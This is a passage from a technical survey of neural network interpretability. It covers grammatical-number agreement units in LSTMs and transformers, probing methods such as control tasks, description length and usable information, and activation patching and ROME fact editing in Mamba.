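| Words before the verb | Full network | Subject only | Intercepts only | Subject without intercepts |
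|---|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 72.7 |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2 | 90.3 | 98.8 | 60.5 |
| the boys near the car | 92.0 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0 | 100 | 7.0 | 99.8 |

The intercepts alone almost always favour a singular verb. Without them, a plural subject is still enough to produce a plural verb, but a singular subject produces a singular verb much less reliably.

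Frequency in the training text cannot explain this default. The plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common as the singular ones, because a form such as "greet" is also the infinitive. The constants in the output layer favour plural verbs on average, but the recurrent layers favour singular ones.

The size of the effect depends on how the method divides the gates. Jumelet and colleagues first used a version that gives the intercepts a larger share. In that version, accuracy without the intercepts was only 14.3% for singular subjects with a plural attractor, compared with 60.5% in the table. Both versions show a singular default, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

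Some of the ablation results fit well with the networks treating the singular as a default. Removing the plural unit causes errors even in "the boys near the cars", where both nouns are plural. Removing the singular unit does little harm in "the boy near the car", perhaps because the default is already correct. In the Italian networks, removing up to ten of the top units reduced average accuracy on plural subjects with a singular attractor to about 10%, which means the networks nearly always chose a singular verb. If they had only lost the subject's number, accuracy would have stayed near 50%.

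But a default preference for singular verbs cannot replace the singular unit. In "the boy near the cars", the network needs that unit to keep the plural noun from changing the verb, and accuracy falls from 87.2% to 54.2% without it. Accuracy also falls by about 17 points in "the boy openly and deliberately", which has no second noun. The most plausible reading combines the two accounts: the network prefers singular verbs by default, and the singular unit keeps other words from overriding that preference.

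### Beyond one trained network

Removing units one at a time can miss units that matter only in combination, and setting a unit to zero may not switch off its function. De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, therefore searched for a small group of units and, at the same time, for the values that would most effectively reverse the choice of verb. For a hidden state $h$, the altered version is

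$$\hat{h} = (1-m)\circ h + m\circ b$$

Each entry of the mask $m$ is 1 if the method changes that unit and 0 otherwise, and $b$ contains the replacement values. Training adjusts both to make the less likely verb form more likely, with a limit on how many units can change. A penalty discourages changes to the network's other predictions.

When the method changed the same units at every word, it reversed 99.3% of verb choices with an average of 3.3 units. It found the plural unit, 776, in all 25 runs of one experiment and the singular unit, 988, in 44% of them. Units 79 and 498 also appeared in every run, although neither had stood out when Lakretz and colleagues removed units one at a time. Both are in the first layer, so the units that can affect agreement are not confined to the second layer. But a unit that can reverse the verb when given an artificial value does not necessarily carry the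 subject's number in normal use.

De Cao and colleagues also trained five new English networks with different starting values. Changing an average of 4.7 units at the subject alone reversed 88.7% of verb choices. Lakretz and colleagues had replicated their main findings with other starting values and training settings. Together with the Italian results, these replications make it unlikely that such concentrated control is an accident of one training run.

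Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained six kinds of recurrent network on an artificial language in which subjects and verbs could nest several levels deep. All six handled longer distances than they had seen in training, but none reliably handled deeper nesting. In one LSTM, a single unit carried the numbers of three nouns in turn, and its values separated singular from plural for each noun shortly before the matching verb. Even a unit that is essential to agreement may therefore have no fixed meaning such as "plural".

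In the Italian study, Lakretz and colleagues speculate that gates make networks more likely to store simple features in single units. One forget gate can protect the subject's number if it is stored in one entry of the memory cell, but if the number were spread over a hundred entries, a hundred gates would have to stay open together. They left testing this idea to future work.

Transformers have no such memory cell, but they seem to share the singular default. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies Pythia-70m, a small six-layer transformer, using sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to express a vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. Each feature is a direction in the vector space and can involve many units.

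To test a feature, they took pairs such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees" and replaced the feature's value in one sentence with its value in the other. They used 367 pairs of verbs to measure how far this shifted the model's preference between singular and plural forms. Except in one set of longer sentences, the features of subject nouns that mattered were all high for plurals and low for singulars. Pythia had several of these features, including one mainly for groups of people and another mainly for concrete objects.

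The strongest of these features in the word vectors had an uneven effect. Lowering it in a plural sentence moved the verb preference 64% of the way to the singular sentence's preference, but raising it in a singular sentence moved the preference only 21% of the way to the plural. Plural nouns acted mainly by suppressing another feature, near the output, that favours singular verbs by default. Jumelet and colleagues found something similar in the LSTM.

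Two larger transformers, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, also marked mainly plurals in their word vectors, with one singular feature between them. In Gemma, removing the strongest plural feature again had more effect than adding it (56% against 26%), but in Llama, adding it had more effect than removing it (69% against 46%). The stronger effect of removal is therefore less general than the plural marking. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several, which makes the number of features hard to interpret.

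Pythia also has trouble with an inner subject, but for a different reason from the LSTM, in which the outer subject occupies the only robust store for number. When the outer subject is plural, Pythia copies a feature promoting plural verbs onto every word of the following clause. In "The boys that the mother", this feature pushes the next verb towards the plural, although the verb should agree with the singular "mother". Removing the feature from the last word strengthened the preference for a singular verb.

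## Measuring how strongly a layer encodes something (2018–2024)

A probe learns from thousands of labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what it learned from them more than what the layer encodes. Suppose a vector identifies the word "boys" but has nothing in common with the vectors of other plural nouns. After enough training sentences with "boys", a probe can learn that this word goes with the label "plural". From 2018, researchers developed several ways to detect such memorising, and these don't always give the same answer about which layer encodes a property best.

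### Untrained networks

One test is to probe an untrained network, as Conneau and colleagues did with whole-sentence vectors. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, gave a two-layer LSTM random weights and compared it with trained networks. Their probes had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech and its supertag, one of 1,327 categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours. In "the boys greet the guy", for example, the supertag of "greet" specifies a subject on its left and an object on its right.

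The table compares the untrained network with a pair of language models that, like ELMo, read in opposite directions. The probes learned from either all the labelled sentences or a random 1% of them.

| Accuracy (%) | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertag, all data | Supertag, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent label | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 60.9 |
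| Untrained LSTM, second layer | 90.5 | 68.7 | 83.5 | 54.4 |
| Language models, first layer | 96.7 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 83.9 |
| Language models, second layer | 96.9 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 82.9 |

When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the language models on part of speech and 8 on supertags. With 1% of the data, it did worse than simply giving each word its most frequent label. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with many examples could recover the neighbouring words from an untrained network's vector and memorise which label went with each combination. They tested this by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from about 1,000 candidates. The untrained LSTMs did better at this than every trained network, so recovering the neighbours cannot explain why the trained networks did better on part of speech and supertags.

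Even in the untrained network, the first layer scored 3 points higher than the second on part of speech. So when the first layer of a trained network scores higher, as in most two-layer translation encoders, some of the difference may come from stacking one layer on another. In the language models, the second layer scored slightly higher when the probe was trained on the full dataset, but the first scored slightly higher when the probe was trained on 1% of it.

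Stacking might have the opposite effect for a subject several words back. In the untrained networks, immediate neighbours were easier to identify from the first layer, but more distant words tended to be easier from the second. An untrained second layer could therefore score higher than the first when the probe tests whether a distant subject is singular or plural. Running Giulianelli and colleagues' pooled probes on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the second layer's advantage could come from depth alone.

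The untrained copy also has to read the same words as the trained network. On supertags, the untrained LSTM, which read in both directions, scored slightly higher (85.4%) than a trained language model that read only from left to right (84.9%). A supertag often depends on the words that follow, which the left-to-right model had not read.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained network still leaves open how much a probe memorises when it reads the trained one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels. For part of speech, they drew one of 45 tags at random for each word in the vocabulary and kept it in every sentence. "Boys" might always count as a verb and "near" as an adjective. These labels have no pattern to learn, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and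 memorising its label. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. It was barely more accurate on the real tags but memorised nearly all the arbitrary control tags. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered accuracy on the real tags. The most popular way to restrain probes was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably raise selectivity.

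Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two layers, along with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word vectors.

| Linear probe, part of speech (%) | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, so a probe there can use a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech. The second layer's accuracy is barely higher than an untrained network's, but its selectivity is almost 11 points higher.

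The second layer's selectivity is higher only because control accuracy fell by 6 points, which means word identity is harder to read there. The higher selectivity therefore doesn't establish that the layer encodes part of speech better. A control score depends on the layer as well as the probe, and *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that it reflects the probe alone. By the control-task measure, the paper's prompting method would be its least selective probe, but another of its tests indicated the opposite.

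The reversal does not occur on every task either. Hewitt and Liang also had probes predict which word each word depends on, and the simplest of these probes had a selectivity of 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

Researchers studying subject number can prevent this kind of memorising by testing the probe on nouns it wasn't trained on, as Conneau and colleagues did. A probe trained on arbitrary noun labels would then do no better than chance. A control task is more informative when the same nouns recur, as in sentences generated from a list of 20 nouns.

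### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagined two people who both have the network's vectors. One also has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.3 bits at 0.81.

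In the version that is easier to apply, called the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block goes without the help of a probe. Both people then train identical probes on that block and use them to encode the next. After each block, they train new probes on everything sent so far. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at positions $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total length is

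$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $x$ stands for the vectors, $y$ for the labels and $\theta_i$ for the weights of the probe after block $i$.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 sentences, half with a singular subject and half with a plural one.

| Labels in the block | First layer, bits per label | First layer, total | Second layer, bits per label | Second layer, total |
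|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 600 | 0.3 | 180 | 0.3 | 180 |
| **1,000** | | **420** | | **510** |

By the last block, both probes are equally good, and an ordinary test might give them the same accuracy. The whole 90-bit difference comes from the second and third blocks, when the probes had been trained on few examples. The subject's number is easier to extract from the first layer, because a probe can learn to read it from fewer sentences.

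Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, also counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, and its training procedure removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. On ELMo's first layer, training reduced a probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real part-of-speech tags, and to 272 and 260 for the control tags.

These are the lengths of the online code for ELMo, in thousands of bits, with accuracy in brackets.

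| Part of speech | Real labels | Control labels |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 173 (93.7%) | 302 (96.3%) |
| First layer | 96 (97.5%) | 515 (91.9%) |
| Second layer | 115 (97.3%) | 717 (89.4%) |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on arbitrary control labels than on real ones, but the code for the control labels was much longer. For the real labels, the code was shortest at the first layer, so description length and accuracy both rank the first layer above the second. Subtracting the real code length from the control code length would rank the second layer higher, as selectivity does, but in both cases only because of the control labels.

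Description length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed only the probe's random starting values, accuracy was higher on the first layer in one run (97.48% against 97.31%) and on the second in another (97.48% against 97.38%). The description lengths of the two layers were clearly different in all five runs.

Another test was more relevant to subject role. The probe took the vectors of two linked words and classified the relation between them as one of 49 types, including the relation between a verb and its subject. On the first layer, it scored modestly higher with the trained ELMo (94.0%) than with a randomised version (90.3%), but the online code was 43% longer for the randomised version (106,000 bits against 74,000). For the trained second layer, the code was 82,000 bits long. These totals combine all the relations, so the first layer's advantage over the second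 may not apply to subjects.

In Voita and Titov's randomised ELMo, the two layers had codes of the same length, whereas Zhang and Bowman's untrained first layer was clearly better than their second. Zhang and Bowman drew every weight from a narrow range around zero, while Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and used random orthonormal matrices, which preserve a vector's length. The way researchers draw an untrained network's weights can therefore affect the comparison of layers.

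### Whether a layer can add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the idea that a good probe should be simple. They defined the amount a vector encodes as mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about a property $T$ that comes from seeing the vector $R$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

If singular and plural subjects are equally common, $H(T)$ is 1 bit. A probe's average loss per label on unlimited new data can never be lower than $H(T \mid R)$. If that loss is 0.3 bits, the vector must have at least 0.7 bits of information about the subject's number. A better probe can only bring this estimate closer to the truth, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best one available. They also question penalising a probe for memorising, since knowing a language includes having memorised its words.

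Under their definition, computation cannot add information about a sentence that was not already in it. It also loses none if every sentence produces different vectors, as is almost certain when the entries are real numbers, because the sentence can then in principle be reconstructed from them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. The same argument applies to a recurrent network that ends up in a different state after every possible opening. After "the boys near the car", both layers would contain the full bit about the subject's number, and so would both layers of an untrained network, so comparing layers would show no difference.

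Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not account for rounding. A real LSTM can lose information for good when a forget gate repeatedly multiplies an entry by a number close to zero. In six of eleven languages, Pimentel and colleagues also measured slightly less information about part of speech in BERT's vectors than in vectors that ignore context, which should be impossible under the theory. They attribute this to limited training data and call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

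*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offered such a definition, and Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, applied it to language models. Their example of an encrypted document makes the same point as Alain and Bengio's printout of a lion: the information is all there, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Usable information counts only what a chosen family of probes, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract:

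$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$ is the lowest average loss per label that any probe in the family can achieve, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(T)$ is the lowest loss without the vector. If the family includes every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a limited family, a layer can increase usable information. For example, suppose two entries in a layer's vector can each be high or low, all four combinations are equally common, and the subject is plural when exactly one entry is high. A linear probe gets 0 bits from this layer, although the mutual information is 1 bit. If the next layer has a single entry that is high only for plural subjects, the usable information there is 1 bit.

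The result depends on which family of probes is used, so that choice needs a justification. In a two-layer LSTM, linear probes suit the hidden states of both layers, because the second layer's gates and the output layer also begin by applying linear functions to those states. Linear probes suit memory cells less well, because a cell's contents pass through a tanh and a gate before reaching the hidden state.

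Hewitt and colleagues also found a way to measure the information a layer adds beyond the word itself. They train one probe on the word's context-free vector and another on that vector together with the layer's vector, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. For part of speech, subtracting the word vector's score from the layer's had given 0.20 bits for ELMo's first layer and 0.16 for its second. The new method gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the first layer's lead had therefore come from information already in the word vectors, much as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. For relations between words, the first layer kept more of its lead, with 1.00 bits against 0.87 for the second.

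The table below compares four measures of part of speech in ELMo. The studies used different probes, and the one in the last row also used a different collection of text.

| Measure | First layer | Second layer | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2% | 96.6% | First |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | Second |
| Description length (lower is better) | 96,000 bits | 115,000 bits | First |
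| Usable information beyond the word vector | 0.22 bits | 0.20 bits | First |

Most of the evidence favours the first layer by a small margin. Selectivity is the exception, but it also reflects how hard it is to identify words from the second layer.

### Typical and unusual subjects

The role of a noun such as "chef" can often be guessed from the word alone. Controls on the probe do not solve this lexical confound, because it comes from the sentences. Papadimitriou and colleagues dealt with it by changing how they chose their test sentences, and left the probe unchanged.

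Each layer of BERT had its own small probe, trained on 864 subjects and 864 objects. Another probe, trained on the word vectors alone, divided the test nouns into typical and unusual ones. A subject counted as typical if this probe classified it as a subject, and as unusual if it classified it as an object. On the unusual nouns, the layer probes' accuracy rose gradually through the first half of BERT.

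Average accuracy can hide a large difference between layers on unusual nouns. In an invented example where 90% of nouns are typical, a lower layer correctly classifies 98% of the typical nouns and 20% of the unusual ones, while a higher layer correctly classifies 95% and 85%. Accuracy on unusual nouns more than quadruples from the lower layer to the higher one, but the average rises only from about 90% to 94%.

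The researchers' choice of unusual nouns exaggerates the rise somewhat. They chose the nouns that the word-vector probe gets wrong, so accuracy starts at zero, and any other probe with slightly different errors would do better. Their second test avoids this problem by swapping the subject and object of ordinary sentences, as in "The onion chopped the chef", and comparing the same noun in both roles. In the higher layers, the probes classified most nouns correctly in both versions, which differ only in word order.

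A noun's rough position in the sentence was not enough to produce this result. When the researchers scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, new probes trained on them did well on typical nouns but no better than chance on unusual ones. The confound comes from the language, not the architecture, so probes for subject role in an LSTM need the same precaution.

A probe trained to identify subjects may learn something broader than a grammatical category, and high accuracy on subjects and objects alone would not reveal this. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained probes on the subjects and objects of transitive verbs in 24 languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. Accuracy was highest in layers 7 to 10. They then applied the probes to subjects of verbs without an object, as in "The lawyer laughed", which were missing from the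 training data. Basque gives these nouns the same case as objects, and probes trained on Basque were more likely than most others to classify them as objects. The probes' decisions also varied with whether a noun was animate and whether the sentence was passive.

### Information that a linear probe misses

A low probe score does not prove that a vector lacks the information, because a probe's performance sets only a minimum on how much information is there. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a clear example of this in gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates like an LSTM but no separate memory cell.

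The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. Networks of every size learned the task, repeating between 95% and 100% of sequences without error. The researchers then looked for a separate set of directions in the final hidden state for each position in the sequence. To test these directions, they replaced the values along them with values from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence. In a second test, they assumed that a symbol has the same direction at every position and that only the size of the value along that direction shows the symbol's position.

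| Successful changes (%), by number of hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Same directions, different sizes | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the smallest networks, the gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller size than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an "onion representation". To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the largest symbol, receives it back as input, removes it from the state and then does the same with the next largest. This saves space, because giving every symbol at every position its own direction would require hundreds of directions in a state with only 48 or 64 entries.

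The same trick could keep a probe from detecting a subject's grammatical number. Suppose one entry of a hidden state equals the latest noun's number plus a tenth of the subject's number, where plural is 1 and singular is −1.

| Words read | Value of the entry |
|---|---|
| the boys near the cars | 1.1 |
| the boy near the cars | 0.9 |
| the boys near the car | −0.9 |
| the boy near the car | −1.1 |

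The four values are all different, so the entry fully determines the subject's number. The plural subjects are at 1.1 and −0.9, and the singular ones are at 0.9 and −1.1. If the four cases are equally common, logistic regression puts its boundary at zero and misclassifies half of them, while even the best single boundary misclassifies a quarter. A probe that first determined the number of the latest noun and subtracted its contribution would always be right.

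A probe with a hidden layer would be enough in this invented case, but such a probe also failed on the real GRUs with 64 units. The probes that succeeded recovered the symbols one at a time, removing each before reading the next, as the network does. The general advice to use a more powerful probe therefore helps only if the probe can learn the right procedure from the available data.

The onion method also worked on the largest networks, which store each position in its own directions, so its success alone does not show how a network stores a sequence. The evidence for onion representations in the small networks therefore depends on the alternatives failing too. The researchers also tried directions for pairs of neighbouring symbols, which explained the networks with 256 units and about half the changes in those with 128, but nothing in the two smallest.

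It is still unclear whether recurrent language models use such a code. With 650 units per layer, the agreement network would fall among the GRUs with separate directions, but predicting Wikipedia text requires far more information than repeating nine symbols. Other researchers' work with linear probes and single units in that network shows that at least much of its encoding of subject number is linear.

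### What to report when comparing layers

For a comparison of how strongly two layers encode subject number at "car", a single accuracy for each layer is not enough. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends reporting every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that simple features of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The useful quantity is how much of the distance between them the probe covers:

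$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The floor, meaning the accuracy a classifier can reach without the model's vectors, can be surprisingly high. Published probes on the language model Llama-2-Chat identified users' age, gender, education and social status with 94% to 98% accuracy. Garg trained a classifier only on short strings of text from the same conversations, and it reached 92% to 98%.

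Ceilings are harder to establish than floors. In Conneau and colleagues' test of subject number, the averaged word vectors scored 82.1%, which serves as the floor, and the translation encoder scored 89.7%. With a ceiling of 100%, the encoder covers 42% of the distance from floor to ceiling. With the estimated ceiling of 88.0%, it covers 129%, which is more than a true ceiling would allow. Papers should therefore report the floor and the raw score alongside the ratio.

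A sound comparison of layers would also include:

- **The same probes on an untrained copy of the network**, with the same layers and reading direction, and a description of how the researchers drew its weights.
- **A check for memorising**, either through control labels or by testing on nouns that the probe has not seen in training. With control labels, both accuracies should appear as well as the difference.
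- **Description length, or accuracy at several amounts of training data**, because the order of two layers can change with the number of examples.
- **Results from linear and non-linear probes over several random starts**, so that readers can see whether a gap between layers is larger than the variation between runs.
- **Separate scores for the cases in which a shortcut fails**, such as sentences with an attractor for subject number and unusual nouns for subject role.

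## The subject of a factual statement in Mamba (2024–2025)

*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) notes that transformers had mostly replaced LSTMs in language modelling by the early 2020s. Researchers returned to recurrence because attention requires a lot of computation on long texts. A transformer keeps vectors for every token it has read and compares each new token with all of them, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network only updates a memory of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

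An LSTM's gates depend on the previous hidden state, so even in training the network has to finish one time step before it can start the next. State-space models avoid this with a linear update, which can be computed for many tokens in parallel. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) made such a model competitive with transformers. Its largest model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba-2.8b, averaged 63.3% on six standard tests, against 59.1% for Pythia-2.8b, a transformer trained on the same text. Many recent models combine recurrent and attention layers. Qwen3.5, for example, has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, according to *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026).

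The main studies of subjects in Mamba are about which entity the subject names, not whether it is singular or plural. A noun such as "boys" shows its number in its form, but the prompt "Michael Jordan professionally played" doesn't contain the answer, "basketball". The network has to combine the tokens of the name, retrieve the sport it learned in training, and make it available at the last token, "played", where it predicts the next word. Locating the subject therefore means finding where the network builds a useful vector for the entity and when later tokens receive it.

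### Inside a Mamba block

Mamba-2.8b is a stack of 64 blocks of the same design, which are its layers. Each token has a residual stream, a vector of 2,560 numbers that every block reads and adds to:

$$r_t^{(\ell)} = r_t^{(\ell-1)} + o_t^{(\ell)}$$

Here $r_t^{(\ell)}$ is the residual stream of token $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $o_t^{(\ell)}$ is the block's output. The block computes that output in five steps, given here without the layer numbers:

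1. **Expansion.** A matrix turns the residual stream into 5,120 numbers, one for each channel: $a_t = W_a r_t$.
2. **Short convolution.** The block mixes each channel's value with its values at the three preceding tokens, then applies SiLU, a smooth non-linear function. The result is $c_t$.
3. **Selective state update.** Each channel has its own recurrent state $m_t$, a memory of 16 numbers. The block updates it and reads from it: $m_t = \bar{A}_t m_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t c_t$ and $s_t = C_t m_t + D c_t$.
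4. **Gate.** A separate path computes $g_t = \text{SiLU}(W_g r_t)$ from the current token alone.
5. **Output.** The block multiplies the two results entry by entry and shrinks them back to the size of the residual stream: $o_t = W_o (s_t \circ g_t)$.

Only the convolution and the state update move information between tokens. The convolution reaches back three tokens, while the recurrent state can carry information from any earlier token. Mamba's gate can take values below 0 or above 1, unlike an LSTM's gates.

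The update is selective because $\bar{A}_t$, $\bar{B}_t$ and $C_t$ depend on the current token. Much of this dependence comes from a positive number, the step size $\Delta_t$, which sets how much of the old state survives:

$$\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$$

The values in $A$ are negative and fixed after training. A large step therefore clears the state and makes room for the current token, while a step near zero leaves the state almost unchanged. Gu and Dao prove that in the simplest case, with one number per state, the update becomes

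$$m_t = (1-u_t)\, m_{t-1} + u_t\, c_t$$

where $u_t$ is between 0 and 1. This is an LSTM memory cell whose forget and input gates always add up to 1.

Earlier state-space models used the same update for every token, so they could not retain some tokens and ignore others. Gu and Dao tested this with small models that had to copy certain tokens scattered at random among filler. Accuracy was 18.3% with a fixed update and 97.0% when they made the update selective and changed nothing else.

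### Activation patching and the indirect effect

Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for the subject entity with activation patching, which tests what information the network uses and needs no trained probe. The method takes three runs. In the clean run, the network processes "Michael Jordan professionally played", and they save its internal vectors. In the corrupted run, the subject is "Pelé" instead, and "soccer" becomes the likely answer. In the patched run, the network processes the Pelé prompt again, but they replace one vector with the one saved from the clean run and let the network compute everything after it.

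If $p$ is the probability of "basketball" in each run, the indirect effect of the copied vector is

$$\text{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

In an invented example, the probability of "basketball" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.38 in the patched run. The indirect effect is the 0.33 gained by patching divided by the 0.55 lost to corruption, or 0.6, so copying this one vector restores 60% of the lost probability. The effect is 0 if copying the vector changes nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean probability.

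The effects of different vectors do not add up to 1, because the same information passes through many of them on its way to the output. Some high values are inevitable. Copying the last token's residual stream after the final layer always gives an effect of 1, since the output depends on nothing else. Copying a single-token subject's vector before the first layer restores the clean prompt. The useful findings are which token of a longer name has the effect and at which layer the effect moves from the subject to the end of the prompt.

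### From the subject's last token to the prompt's last token

Sen Sharma and colleagues applied this to Mamba-2.8b with 400 facts of six kinds, including countries' capitals, people's occupations and companies' headquarters. Copying the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject, such as "Jordan", in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Up to layer 46, copying the vector at the prompt's last token did almost nothing, and after that the effect jumped to 1.

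The researchers also copied the block output, the gate and the state-space output separately, over ten neighbouring layers at a time, to see which was responsible. The table compares these with a transformer's modules, including its MLPs, which are small networks that process each token on its own.

| Vector copied | Subject's last token, early and middle layers | Prompt's last token, late layers |
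|---|---|---|
| Mamba, block output | Strong | Strong |
| Mamba, state-space output | Weak | Strong |
| Mamba, gate | Weak | Weaker still |
| Transformer, MLP output | Strong | Weak |
| Transformer, attention output | Weak | Strong |

The state-space output behaves like attention, which makes sense because both bring in information from earlier tokens. But no component of Mamba behaves like the transformer's MLPs, which have strong effects at the subject and little effect at the end. Compared with Pythia-2.8b, Mamba showed a less clear division between components but a sharper one between layers.

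A further experiment tested how the vector at the subject's last token has its effect. The researchers again restored that vector from the clean run, but held one component at the same token to its values from the corrupted run, so the restored vector could act only through the remaining paths. Below layers 27 and 28, blocking any of the three components reduced the effect considerably. The reduction was largest for the block output, followed by the gate and then the state-space output.

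This suggests that the network processes the entity at "Jordan" until about layer 28, and that later tokens can then use the vector without much further processing at that token. The ranking of the components deserves less weight, because the block output combines the gate and the state-space output, so blocking it blocks both. At the prompt's last token, blocking the state-space output or the block output greatly reduced the effect in layers 47 to 50, so the network had apparently not finished producing the answer when the effect first appeared at the last token.

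### Editing a fact

If a matrix helps the network recall a fact, changing that matrix should change the fact. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with ROME (rank-one model editing), a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues had developed for GPT models. It treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns an output, the value, for each input, the key. To make the network complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England", ROME takes the key $k_*$ at the subject's last token and searches for a value $v_*$ that leads to the new answer. In its simplest form, the edit is

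$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\, k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} k_*}$$

The new matrix maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. It gives the same output as the old matrix for inputs at right angles to $k_*$, and its output for other inputs changes in proportion to their overlap with $k_*$. The full method also takes into account which inputs are common, to limit side effects.

The researchers tried 2,000 such edits on each of the matrices $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$, layer by layer. A good edit had to make the new answer more likely than the true one, still work when the prompt was reworded, and leave answers about similar subjects unchanged. Good edits were possible in all three matrices over a range of early and middle layers, and $W_o$ gave the best results. Edits to $W_a$ in early layers often failed when the prompt was reworded, and edits to $W_g$ failed suddenly at some middle layers. For $W_g$ and $W_o$, results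 also worsened after about layer 43.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the network stored the original fact in that place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared editing with activation patching on 652 facts in the transformer GPT-J. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well ROME worked, and adding the patching result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. An edit can evidently introduce a new answer at a layer that contributed little to recalling the old one. The decline after layer 43 in Mamba is more informative than the successes at earlier layers, because an edit at the subject should come too late once the information has reached the end of the prompt.

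A linear map also approximated the step from subject to answer about equally well in Mamba and Pythia. For each of 26 relations, such as a country's capital, Sen Sharma and colleagues used five examples to estimate one linear map from the subject's vector to the answer. The maps gave the correct answer for more than half the facts in 10 relations for Mamba and 11 for Pythia. The maps did poorly in both models when a relation had many possible answers.

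### Blocking what a token passes on

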